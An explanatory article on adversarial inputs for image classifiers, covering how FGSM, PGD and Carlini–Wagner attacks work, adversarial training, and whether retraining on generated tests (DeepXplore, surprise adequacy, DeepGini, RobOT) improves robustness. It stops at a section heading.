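# Retraining on adversarial test inputs: whether it improves robustness, and how the naturalness of such inputs is measured

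## How adversarial inputs are made and used for retraining

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or generated so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its correct label is clear. The best-studied cases come from image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Changing a photograph's pixels in the right pattern, by amounts too small to notice, can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this in 2013, and most later work uses the term "adversarial example".

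An ordinary test set holds only the inputs that somebody happened to collect, so software testers built test generators, programs that produce more inputs meant to expose a model's errors. Programmers can't fix these errors by editing code, as they would an ordinary bug, so they usually retrain the model, which means training the finished model further on the generated inputs with their correct labels. Papers on test generators often end with this retraining and report that the model has become more robust, meaning harder to fool.

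The value of that report depends on whether the testers tried the retrained model on more inputs of the kind it had just trained on or on something else. If they also scored the generated inputs for naturalness (how closely an input resembles those the model would receive in use), it also depends on what the score measured. Working through one small case by hand makes both issues easier to follow.

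### The loss and its gradient

Training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y of the input x. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

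Whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a gradient-based attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input x to raise it. The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to x, written ∇ₓL, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss.

Suppose a linear classifier for three-pixel images has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no bias term. Its input is x = (0.3, 0.5, 0.4), where each value is a brightness between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted sum 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3. Because the score is positive, the classifier predicts the positive class, which is correct. The logistic loss for a positive input with score s is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), or about 0.55 here. Its gradient with respect to the input is −0.43 times the weights, or about (−0.85, 0.43, −0.21), where 0.43 is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. So the loss rises if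 the first and third pixels get darker and the second gets brighter.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by exactly ε. This ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any one pixel. In the example, the signs are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the input becomes (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) and its score becomes 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.15 = −0.05, so the classifier now picks the wrong class.

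The budget caps each pixel separately, so changing the third pixel by the full ε doesn't limit changes to the others, and it lowers the score slightly. The total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, and no other change within the budget lowers the score further. FGSM is therefore exact for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. In telling handwritten 3s from 7s, their logistic regression model's error rose from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

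The same sum explains why images are so easy to attack. If an image has n pixels and the average absolute weight is m, the attack can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε is fixed. The three-pixel example needed a change of 0.1 per pixel, but Goodfellow and colleagues show a successful attack on GoogLeNet, a large network that classifies photographs, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

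FGSM treats the loss as linear near x, but a neural network is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for this to work, and that their linearity is what causes adversarial inputs. Later evidence is mixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the score of the wrong class rose almost linearly along it (correlation above 0.9). *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the separate linear pieces that make up a network's output. It found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one, and concluded that this falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation. The two findings are probably compatible, since a score can rise almost linearly along a path that crosses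 many small pieces. Either way, an attacker who takes one big step may overshoot or stray from the direction that increases the loss.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

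Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection: it pulls any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

In the example, suppose the iteration starts from x itself with α = 0.04. The first step gives (0.26, 0.54, 0.36) with score 0.16, and the second gives (0.22, 0.58, 0.32) with score 0.02. The third would give (0.18, 0.62, 0.28), which is 0.12 away from the original on every pixel, so the projection brings it back to (0.2, 0.6, 0.3), with score −0.05. This is the same input FGSM produces, because the gradient of a linear score never changes direction. In a network the gradient does change direction, which makes the extra steps worthwhile.

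PGD could still get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is well below its highest value. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each image they tested. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. They did not prove this, and they acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher loss may exist that gradient methods do not find.

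### The Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and push the loss as high as it will go. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. The version of their attack for ordinary straight-line distance is

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The change to the image is δ, and Zᵢ is the logit of class i, its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The function f stays positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than t, and it stops falling once t leads by κ, so κ sets how confident the mistake should be. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search, rerunning the optimiser for each candidate, and prefer the smallest c that still yields an error.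 To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which cannot leave that range, and let the optimiser vary v freely.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found that the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which most earlier work had suggested.

If the three-pixel classifier gives the negative class a logit of 0 and the positive class a logit of w·x, f is the score, with a floor at −κ. Here κ is 0.05, to match the FGSM result. With c = 0.05, changing the input further would increase the distance term by more than it would reduce c·f, so the optimum has a score of 0.17 and is still classified correctly. From c ≈ 0.133 upwards, the optimum is (0.167, 0.567, 0.367), with a score of −0.05.

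Unlike in the FGSM input, the change here is proportional to the weights, so the first pixel changes the most. It moves by 0.133, which is over the FGSM budget of 0.1, but the straight-line length of the whole change is smaller, at 0.153 against 0.173 for FGSM. Which perturbation is smaller therefore depends on how size is measured. The literature uses three measures: L∞, the largest change to any one pixel; L2, the straight-line distance; and L0, the number of pixels altered. Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each and remark that none is a perfect measure of what people perceive as similar.

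All three methods need access to the model's weights, or at least to its gradients. Testers usually have this access to their own models, and they adopted the attacks as test generators. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used PGD and Carlini–Wagner to generate tests, and scored their naturalness automatically with the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) used FGSM and PGD alongside a generator that rotates, blurs and brightens images.

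### Retraining on a fixed set, and adversarial training

The small classifier can be retrained on the FGSM input (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) with its correct label. One training step on the logistic loss with learning rate 1 adds 0.51 times this input to the weights, where 0.51 is the probability the classifier gave to the wrong class. The new weights are about (2.10, −0.69, 0.65). The score of the original input rises from 0.30 to 0.55, and the lowest score that any change within ε = 0.1 can give it rises from −0.05 to about 0.20, so no change of that size can now make the classifier mislabel the original input.

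Then darken the image: subtract 0.3 from every pixel, as dusk might. The input becomes (0, 0.2, 0.1). The old classifier gave it −0.15, which is wrong. The retrained classifier gives it about −0.07, which is still wrong. The step moved the score the right way but not far enough, and a tester who tried only fresh FGSM inputs at ε = 0.1 would report a repaired model and never see the remaining fault. (Three weights prove nothing about real networks, where the same step might fix the darkened image or make it worse. The point is only that success on one kind of input does not settle the other.)

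In the retraining method Yang and colleagues describe, the tester generates a set of adversarial inputs, adds it to the original training data, and minimises the average loss over both. The generated inputs fooled the old model, and the set is not updated with inputs that would fool the new one. Citing earlier work, Yang and colleagues warn that a model retrained this way mainly withstands the specific attacks it trained on and may not withstand others.

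They also describe a repeated version, closer to how developers maintain software. It splits the training data into parts, transforms the images in one part, and keeps those that the current model gets wrong and that also raise neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that a test set activates above a threshold. It then retrains the model on the enlarged data and repeats the process with the new model on the next part. Each round provides new inputs, but the number of rounds is limited to the number of parts.

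Adversarial training goes all the way and makes new adversarial inputs against the current model at every training step. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes of at most ε per pixel, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximization attacks the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model as usual on the inputs the attack returns. In practice, the algorithm runs PGD on each image in a batch using the current weights, updates the weights on the altered images, and repeats with the next batch. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such updates lower the objective if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss on adversarial inputs still fell steadily in the experiments of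 Mądry and colleagues.

If the min–max objective is close to zero, no allowed change fools the model on typical data, whatever method an attacker uses. A low loss on a fixed set of adversarial inputs does not guarantee this, because the worst inputs can change when the weights do. In the three-pixel case, the retrained weights happen to keep their signs, so the old FGSM input is still the worst one at ε = 0.1.

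The claim depends on the strength of the inner attack, though. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained this way with FGSM, giving equal weight to the clean image and its altered copy. On MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the network's error on FGSM inputs at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. On FGSM inputs made against the original network, which a tester with a saved test set would have, the new network's error was 19.6%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or more, so the improvement depended on the direction of the change. But all these tests used FGSM. Mądry and colleagues later found that for large ε, networks trained on FGSM inputs overfit to them and show no robustness against PGD.

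Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image, which meant seven extra gradient computations for each weight update. The method also needs large networks. Some of the small networks they trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

### Clean and robust accuracy

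Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change of size at most ε. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, notes that the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it.

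The spread can be large. These are figures that Mądry and colleagues report for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at one budget, ε = 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, against a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

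Somebody could truthfully report a robust accuracy of 64% or of 46% for this network. (The clean figure has a price in it too. Ordinary training of the wider of their two network designs reached 95.2%.)

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the smoothed outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's later attacks succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. The defence had stopped particular algorithms from finding adversarial inputs, but those inputs still existed.

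The budget matters just as much. On the single test input of the worked example, the retrained classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% at ε = 0.1 and 0% at ε = 0.2, because the smallest per-pixel change that flips its prediction is about 0.16 (up from about 0.09 before retraining). Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect in a real network. Their MNIST model, trained at ε = 0.3, kept at least 89% accuracy at that budget under the strongest attack they ran, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. They also pointed out that a figure reported in earlier work, 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 when tested with FGSM alone, was impossible. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell the images apart.

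Evaluation practice has since become stricter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such experiments, tells researchers to state exactly which changes the attacker may make, report clean accuracy, use the strongest attacks available, and verify that a larger budget gives more successful attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks and reports the worst case across all four. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε instead of the result at a single budget.

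### Small, valid, correctly labelled, natural

A budget on pixel changes is meant to ensure that the altered picture still shows what the original showed. The budget limits perturbation size, which is only the distance from the original input, but it is used as a stand-in for label preservation, validity and naturalness. Label preservation means that the altered input still has the original's label. Validity means that people recognise the input as belonging to the model's task. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one to which a human can confidently assign a label from the task's own list. They distinguish naturalness from validity with the example of a digitally edited photograph of a dog, which may look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

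A small change to an input can change its correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. They then searched for changes within the usual per-pixel budgets that would make people label an image differently. At ε = 0.3, the budget both Mądry and Yang used in their MNIST experiments, an automatic search succeeded for 21% of images and a manual one for 26%. At ε = 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. One defended model was mathematically guaranteed to have 87% accuracy at ε = 0.4, but it agreed with human labellers on 12% of the hand-made images. It kept giving the old label to digits that had become different digits, which counts as robustness under the formal definition.

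*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes CIFAR-10 colour photographs altered by 8/255 per pixel as perceptually similar to the originals. At 16/255, the amount Yang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, some images look untouched and others partly modified. At 32/255, the changes are plainly visible and often alter the true label.

Lost labels matter particularly for retraining because a generated input normally inherits the label of its seed, the image it started from. Riccio and Tonella ran the generator Sinvad on photographs of house numbers, using only images of the digit 5 as seeds. Human assessors accepted 90% of the resulting images as house-number digits, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. Retraining on them with the inherited labels would mostly teach the model to misclassify digits.

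Tiny pixel changes have the opposite defect. An FGSM image at 8/255 usually keeps its label and remains easy to recognise, but its noise is computed from the model's gradient, and Riccio and Tonella observe that such corruptions are hard to find in the real world unless a camera malfunctions. They consider tools of this kind more relevant to security testing than to testing a system's ordinary operation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions even their relevance to security, arguing that the small-perturbation rules do not capture real-life security concerns. If the three pixels in the worked example are treated as a photograph, the darkened input exceeds the FGSM budget by a factor of three but is still much closer to what a camera would produce.

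## DeepXplore and RobOT, two tools that retrain on the tests they generate

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test generator of the same name that searches for errors on images altered well beyond the usual perturbation budgets, such as a photograph darkened as if by dusk. In one test it generated, a self-driving car network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

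After changes this large, the original label may no longer be correct, and someone may have to check it. DeepXplore avoids this check with differential testing, a technique from ordinary software testing. It gives the same input to several models trained for the same task and treats any disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong.

### How DeepXplore generates a test

The search starts from a seed image that all the models put in the same class c. DeepXplore picks one model j at random, and one neuron n that no test has activated so far. It then changes the image x to increase

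(sum over all k ≠ j of Fₖ(x)[c]) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term stays high while the other models give class c a high probability. The second increases the total as model j gives c a lower probability, and the third increases it as the unused neuron becomes active. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

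DeepXplore increases this total by gradient ascent. It computes the total's gradient G with respect to the pixels, adds s · G to the image, where s is the step size, and repeats until model j and the others disagree. Then it saves the image as a test, records which neurons the image activated, and goes on to the next seed.

To keep images realistic without a perturbation budget, DeepXplore alters G before each step so that only certain kinds of change are possible:

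- Under the lighting constraint, all pixels get brighter or darker by the same amount, and the average of G decides which.
- A second constraint confines the change to one small rectangle, as if something blocked part of the camera.
- A third adds several tiny black patches, which imitate dirt on the lens.

These rules limit the kind of change and put no direct cap on its size. (Harel-Canada and colleagues later questioned whether the images look natural.)

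The three-pixel classifier and its retrained version can serve as a pair of models with no hidden neurons, so the third term drops out. Suppose DeepXplore picks the retrained classifier as model j, sets λ₁ = 1 and allows only lighting changes. Darkening the image (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) increases the total because it lowers the retrained classifier's probability faster than the original's. But the original classifier's prediction changes first, once every pixel has lost more than 0.2. The two models then disagree, and the search stops.

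Once about 0.26 is taken off every pixel, the retrained classifier is wrong too. The dusk image has 0.3 taken off, so both classifiers make the same mistake on it and differential testing would not flag it. Differential testing misses errors that all the models share, and with only two models, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

Pei and colleagues found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of 15 networks, starting from 2,000 seeds each time. The networks included image classifiers, steering networks and malware detectors.

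### Neuron coverage

The third term of the objective serves neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds the threshold t for at least one test. (The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the text and the experiments use "at least one".)

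Suppose a network has eight neurons and a picture of a red car activates five of them. Coverage is then 5/8, or 62.5%. A second picture activates three neurons, two of which the first also activated, so together the pictures cover six neurons, or 75%. A third picture that activates only neurons from among those six does not raise coverage, even if the network misclassifies it.

Code coverage is nearly useless for testing neural networks, because almost any input runs all the code. With ten random inputs, Pei and colleagues reached 100% code coverage on every network they tried, but neuron coverage stayed below 34% at an activation threshold of t = 0.75.

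Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on MNIST three times with the coverage term (λ₂ = 1) and three times without it (λ₂ = 0). With the term, coverage was only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points higher, and the number of disagreements fell, in the first run from 871 to 776. They still counted this as a success because the tests had become more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average pixel-by-pixel distance between the generated images and their seeds, which rose from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run. This increase shows that the images had moved further from their seeds, but not that they differed more from one another. A more heavily altered image may also be less natural.

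Coverage is also hard to use for choosing among existing tests. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) points out that under one common variant, which counts the most active neurons in each layer, about 1% of a test set is enough to reach the coverage of the whole set, which leaves the other 99% unranked. Later studies found that coverage is only weakly related to robustness after retraining.

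### What 100 extra images did

Pei and colleagues retrained three small LeNet networks that had been trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images. They added 100 of DeepXplore's images to the training data and trained for five more epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, they did the same with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 adversarial ones. Except in the gallery of examples, their image experiments used only the lighting constraint, so the added images were presumably lighter or darker digits.

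DeepXplore gave each image the label that most of the models chose, on the assumption that the majority is more likely to be right. This avoids the work of labelling by hand, but if two of three models make the same error, retraining would teach the third to make it too.

DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by 1–3% more than either alternative. The abstract shortens this to an improvement of up to 3%, which readers could easily mistake for a comparison of the same network before and after retraining.

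Pei and colleagues also don't say which images they used to measure accuracy. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists DeepXplore among the tools that were evaluated on validation-set accuracy and not on robustness. If so, the gain was in clean accuracy, and the retraining and scoring inputs came from different sources. That separation is good practice, but the experiment gives no evidence that the networks became harder to fool.

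The 3-point lead is a little puzzling, because Pei and colleagues report that the three networks scored 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96% on the MNIST test images, so a perfect score would add at most 1.7 points. The lead is possible only if the networks in this experiment started with lower accuracy, if retraining on the random or adversarial images lowered accuracy, or if the images used to measure accuracy were harder than the standard ones.

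### Choosing tests by surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) objected in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that neuron coverage describes a whole set of tests but gives little information about any single test. They instead proposed surprise adequacy, which measures how far the network's response to an input is from its responses to the training data.

The outputs of the chosen neurons form a list of numbers, the activation trace. For the distance-based version of surprise, the tester considers the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as the new input, and measures the distance a from the new input's trace to the nearest of theirs. The tester then measures the distance b from that nearest trace to the closest training trace in any other class. The surprise is a/b. If b is 4, the surprise is 0.5 when a is 2 and 1.5 when a is 6. A likelihood-based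 version is the negative logarithm of the estimated density of training traces around the new trace.

Kim and colleagues wanted test sets to cover the whole range of inputs from familiar to surprising, not just the most surprising ones. A traffic sign would be a surprising input for an animal classifier, for example, but it wouldn't be a useful test.

To test this, they ran five attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, and grouped each attack's images by surprise. The four groups covered the lowest quarter of the surprise range, the lower half, the lower three quarters, and the full range. From each group they drew 100 images at random, retrained the network for five epochs, and repeated this 20 times.

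According to the abstract, sampling by surprise improves accuracy against adversarial inputs "by up to 77.5%". This figure comes from MNIST under FGSM, with the distance-based measure. Average accuracy was 15.60% for networks retrained on images from the lowest quarter of the surprise range and 27.69% for those retrained on images from the full range, a difference of about 12 percentage points. (The text gives 28.69%, but the table and the 77.5% figure agree on 27.69%.) Both groups were retrained on 100 images, so the figure compares two ways of choosing them. Before any retraining, accuracy was 11.65%.

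It was also one of the best cases. The full range gave the top result in 13 of 23 configurations. With the likelihood-based measure on the same network and attack, the full range gave the worst of the four results, 23.70% compared with 25.81% for the lowest quarter.

Kim and colleagues scored each retrained network on the full set of images from which they had drawn the 100 used for retraining. Each attack had 10,000 images, so this overlap could raise the score by at most about one percentage point. A bigger limitation is that all the scoring images came from the same attack as the retraining images, run against the network before it was retrained.

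On MNIST, accuracy against one version of the basic iterative method, an attack close to PGD, rose from 9.38% to between 93% and 96% after retraining on 100 images, whichever range the images came from. Mądry and colleagues needed new attacks at every training step to reach 89% against fresh PGD inputs at their perturbation budget. It seems more likely that the saved images no longer fooled the network than that retraining on 100 of them had made it robust.

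Kim and colleagues also retrained a steering network on 100 of DeepXplore's images at a time. On images with a single blocked rectangle, the network's mean squared error fell from 0.42 to between 0.054 and 0.059. Retraining clearly helped on images of that type, but the choice of range made almost no difference.

### Uncertainty and loss

Testers can generate far more inputs than people can label, so DeepGini, the method of Feng and colleagues, ranks unlabelled tests by how unsure the model is. Testers then label the highest-ranked tests and retrain on them. With two classes, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) is more likely to be wrong than one of (0.9, 0.1). DeepGini measures this uncertainty with the Gini impurity, one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.5 for the first prediction and 0.18 for the second. Testers can compute it from the model's output, without access to its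 neurons.

Ranking tests by impurity works poorly for confident mistakes, which adversarial inputs often cause. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 and the wrong one 0.99, the impurity is only 0.02, so the test goes to the bottom of the list. Yet its logistic loss is 4.6, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

Wang and colleagues built RobOT around the loss. Adversarial training searches for high-loss inputs, so they reasoned that high-loss tests should also be the most useful for retraining. But some seeds are harder than others, so if tests are ranked by the loss itself (which they call the zero-order loss), a weak attack on a hard seed can rank above the best attack on an easy one. They wanted to know how close a test comes to the highest loss available around its own seed.

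### The first-order loss

Let x₀ be the seed, x′ the test, and g the gradient of the loss at x′. For another image z close to x′, the loss is higher than at x′ by roughly ⟨z − x′, g⟩, where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The first-order loss is the largest such rise that the budget still allows:

FOL(x′) = max over z within ε of x₀ of ⟨z − x′, g⟩

To solve this, write z − x′ as (z − x₀) − (x′ − x₀). The second part is fixed. In the first, each pixel can move by up to ε, and the best choice is to move it the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, exactly as FGSM does. This contributes ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, written ‖g‖₁, so that

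FOL(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x₀, g⟩

Wang and colleagues took this formula from earlier work on the convergence of adversarial training. It costs one gradient computation per test.

In the three-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the seed has an FOL of 0.149. The two PGD steps reduce it to 0.097 and then 0.035. At the final input (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) it is zero, because every pixel has moved by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. A low FOL thus means that further attack steps can increase the loss only slightly.

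However, FOL is also close to zero when the model classifies an input correctly and with near certainty, because the gradient is then close to zero even though the loss is tiny.

The other problem arises when the budget is a straight-line distance, as it is in many test generators. For this case, Wang and colleagues give the formula ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the length of the gradient. The same derivation should keep the second term, −⟨x′ − x₀, g⟩, and without it the score can rank inputs in the wrong order. In the three-pixel example, the worst input within a straight-line distance of 0.1 scores 0.111, while the untouched seed scores 0.098. With the second term included, the worst input scores zero, as it should.

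### How RobOT selects tests and when it stops

RobOT sorts the generated tests by FOL and offers two ways of choosing among them. The first divides the range of FOL values into equal sections and draws the same number of tests at random from each. The second takes half its tests from the top of the list and half from the bottom, which mixes weak attacks with strong ones. Both spread the selection out, much as Kim and colleagues advise. Wang and colleagues compared the selected tests and found that DeepGini often selected those with lower loss.

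The tool can also generate its own tests, with a search that resembles DeepXplore's. It climbs the gradient of

P(c₂) + … + P(cₖ) − P(c₁) + λ · FOL(x′)

where P(c₁) is the probability of the model's first choice and the others are its next most likely classes. Runner-up classes replace DeepXplore's other models, and FOL replaces the unused neuron. The search explores both ends of the FOL range and saves a test when the predicted class changes within the budget.

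After each round of generation, RobOT adds the tests to the training data, retrains the model and measures its accuracy on a separate set of adversarial inputs. RobOT stops when that accuracy reaches the user's target or the testing budget runs out.

A tester could also watch FOL values and conclude, once they settle, that more rounds of retraining would bring little. Wang and colleagues attacked three versions of each network: the original, one retrained with 5% of the generated tests, and one retrained with 10%. The more robust the version, the more closely the FOL values of its adversarial inputs clustered around zero. However, flat gradients alone could produce the same pattern, and the published algorithm doesn't use FOL to decide when to stop.

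### RobOT's results

Wang and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They generated tests with FGSM and PGD together, and separately with DeepXplore and two other coverage-guided tools, DLFuzz and ADAPT. They selected 1% to 10% of the tests, retrained the models for 10 epochs (40 for CIFAR-10), and scored them on 10,000 FGSM and 10,000 PGD inputs.

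The RobOT paper reports a 67.02% increase in robustness, 50.65% higher than DeepGini's. The second figure is relative. The introduction describes it as 50.65% more improvement, which means RobOT's gain was about one and a half times DeepGini's. The first figure is most likely in percentage points of accuracy on adversarial inputs, like the other gains in the paper, although the paper doesn't show how either figure was calculated. If the first figure is in percentage points, DeepGini gained about 44 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed after retraining on FGSM and PGD inputs. The largest drop was on SVHN, from 88.84% to 87.13%.

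Wang and colleagues scored the models retrained on FGSM and PGD inputs using inputs from the same two attacks with the same settings. They define robustness as accuracy under an attack on the model being evaluated, which would require new inputs for each retrained model. But they describe one scoring set per dataset, which suggests a fixed set. If they generated it by attacking the original model, the scores are probably too high, for the same reason as in the surprise experiment.

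The models retrained on the coverage-guided tools' tests had a harder evaluation, because it used FGSM and PGD inputs and their retraining data came from neither method. They still gained 53.39% on average with ADAPT, 48.36% with DeepXplore and 31.18% with DLFuzz. On the three simpler datasets, FGSM and PGD tests often gave larger gains than any of these three tools. Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt coverage-guided testing. It may be one, but the FGSM and PGD tests also had the advantage of matching the evaluation inputs.

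To their credit, they ran the reverse check too. They took the models retrained on FGSM and PGD inputs and scored them on tests from the other three tools. These are the accuracies, averaged over RobOT's two selection methods and DeepGini:

| Dataset | DeepXplore tests | DLFuzz tests | ADAPT tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.1% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 44.6% | 33.6% | 43.3% |
| SVHN | 34.6% | 31.0% | 24.5% |
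| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 13.9% | 17.6% |

Much of the robustness did not carry over to tests from other generators. Across the datasets, accuracy was about 19 points lower on DeepXplore's tests than on FGSM and PGD inputs, 26 points lower on DLFuzz's and 23 points lower on ADAPT's. Wang and colleagues conclude that retraining on inputs from attacks alone is not enough. RobOT's selection by FOL still beat DeepGini's in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 with DeepXplore's tests, for instance, the method that takes both ends of the list reached 25.3%, compared with 12.9% for DeepGini.

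Wang and colleagues also ran their own generator, RobOT, and ADAPT for equal time. After 20 minutes, ADAPT had produced more tests (an average of 17,864, against 13,667 for RobOT), but the models retrained on RobOT's tests scored higher, 51.1% against 34.2%. The scoring inputs again came from FGSM and PGD, which increase the same loss that FOL measures.

Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *QuoTe*, extended the approach to fairness as well as robustness, and to tabular data as well as images.

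### Selection against random choice

Most of these experiments compare one selection method with another. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) gives some recent figures on whether selection beats picking at random. Its method suits testers who can see only a model's answers. It trains a small substitute network to imitate the model, makes many slightly altered copies of the substitute, and ranks adversarial inputs by how many copies change their answer. An input whose answer changes easily probably lies near the model's decision boundary.

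They used two attacks, FGSM and JSMA, to generate inputs for two kinds of network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They set aside a random tenth of each attack's inputs for scoring and chose the retraining inputs from the rest. This removes the overlap between retraining and scoring images, but both sets still came from the same attack on the same model.

Rahman and Eisty's method came first or tied for first in 11 of the 24 comparisons they list, and random selection beat it in 8. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that the method gives consistently larger accuracy gains than the alternatives. In the three comparisons for one MNIST network (VGG-16) under FGSM, retraining on the inputs their method chose lowered accuracy on the held-out adversarial inputs by 10 to 28 points, while random selection raised it by 14 to 19.

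The older methods did no better overall. DeepGini beat random selection in 8 of the 24 comparisons, all on the other network, ResNet-20. Selecting the top-ranked inputs by distance-based surprise beat random selection in only 2, which fits Kim and colleagues' warning against choosing for surprise alone. Rather unexpectedly, ranking by neuron coverage beat random selection in 18.

Many of the margins are a point or less, and some of the paper's other scores look wrong. For example, random selection gets a fault detection rate of 1.06 in one row, but the rate should not exceed 1. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight. Still, random selection is a strong baseline here, and testers who claim that a ranking helps retraining should include it.

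## Whether retraining against one test generator helps against another

In RobOT's experiments, much of the robustness gained by retraining on FGSM and PGD inputs did not carry over to tests from other tools. Among researchers who tried more networks and generators, some found no transfer, while one group reports that accuracy on unseen test images rose from about 3% to 80%. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their evaluation images.

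### Coverage and robustness in 100 networks

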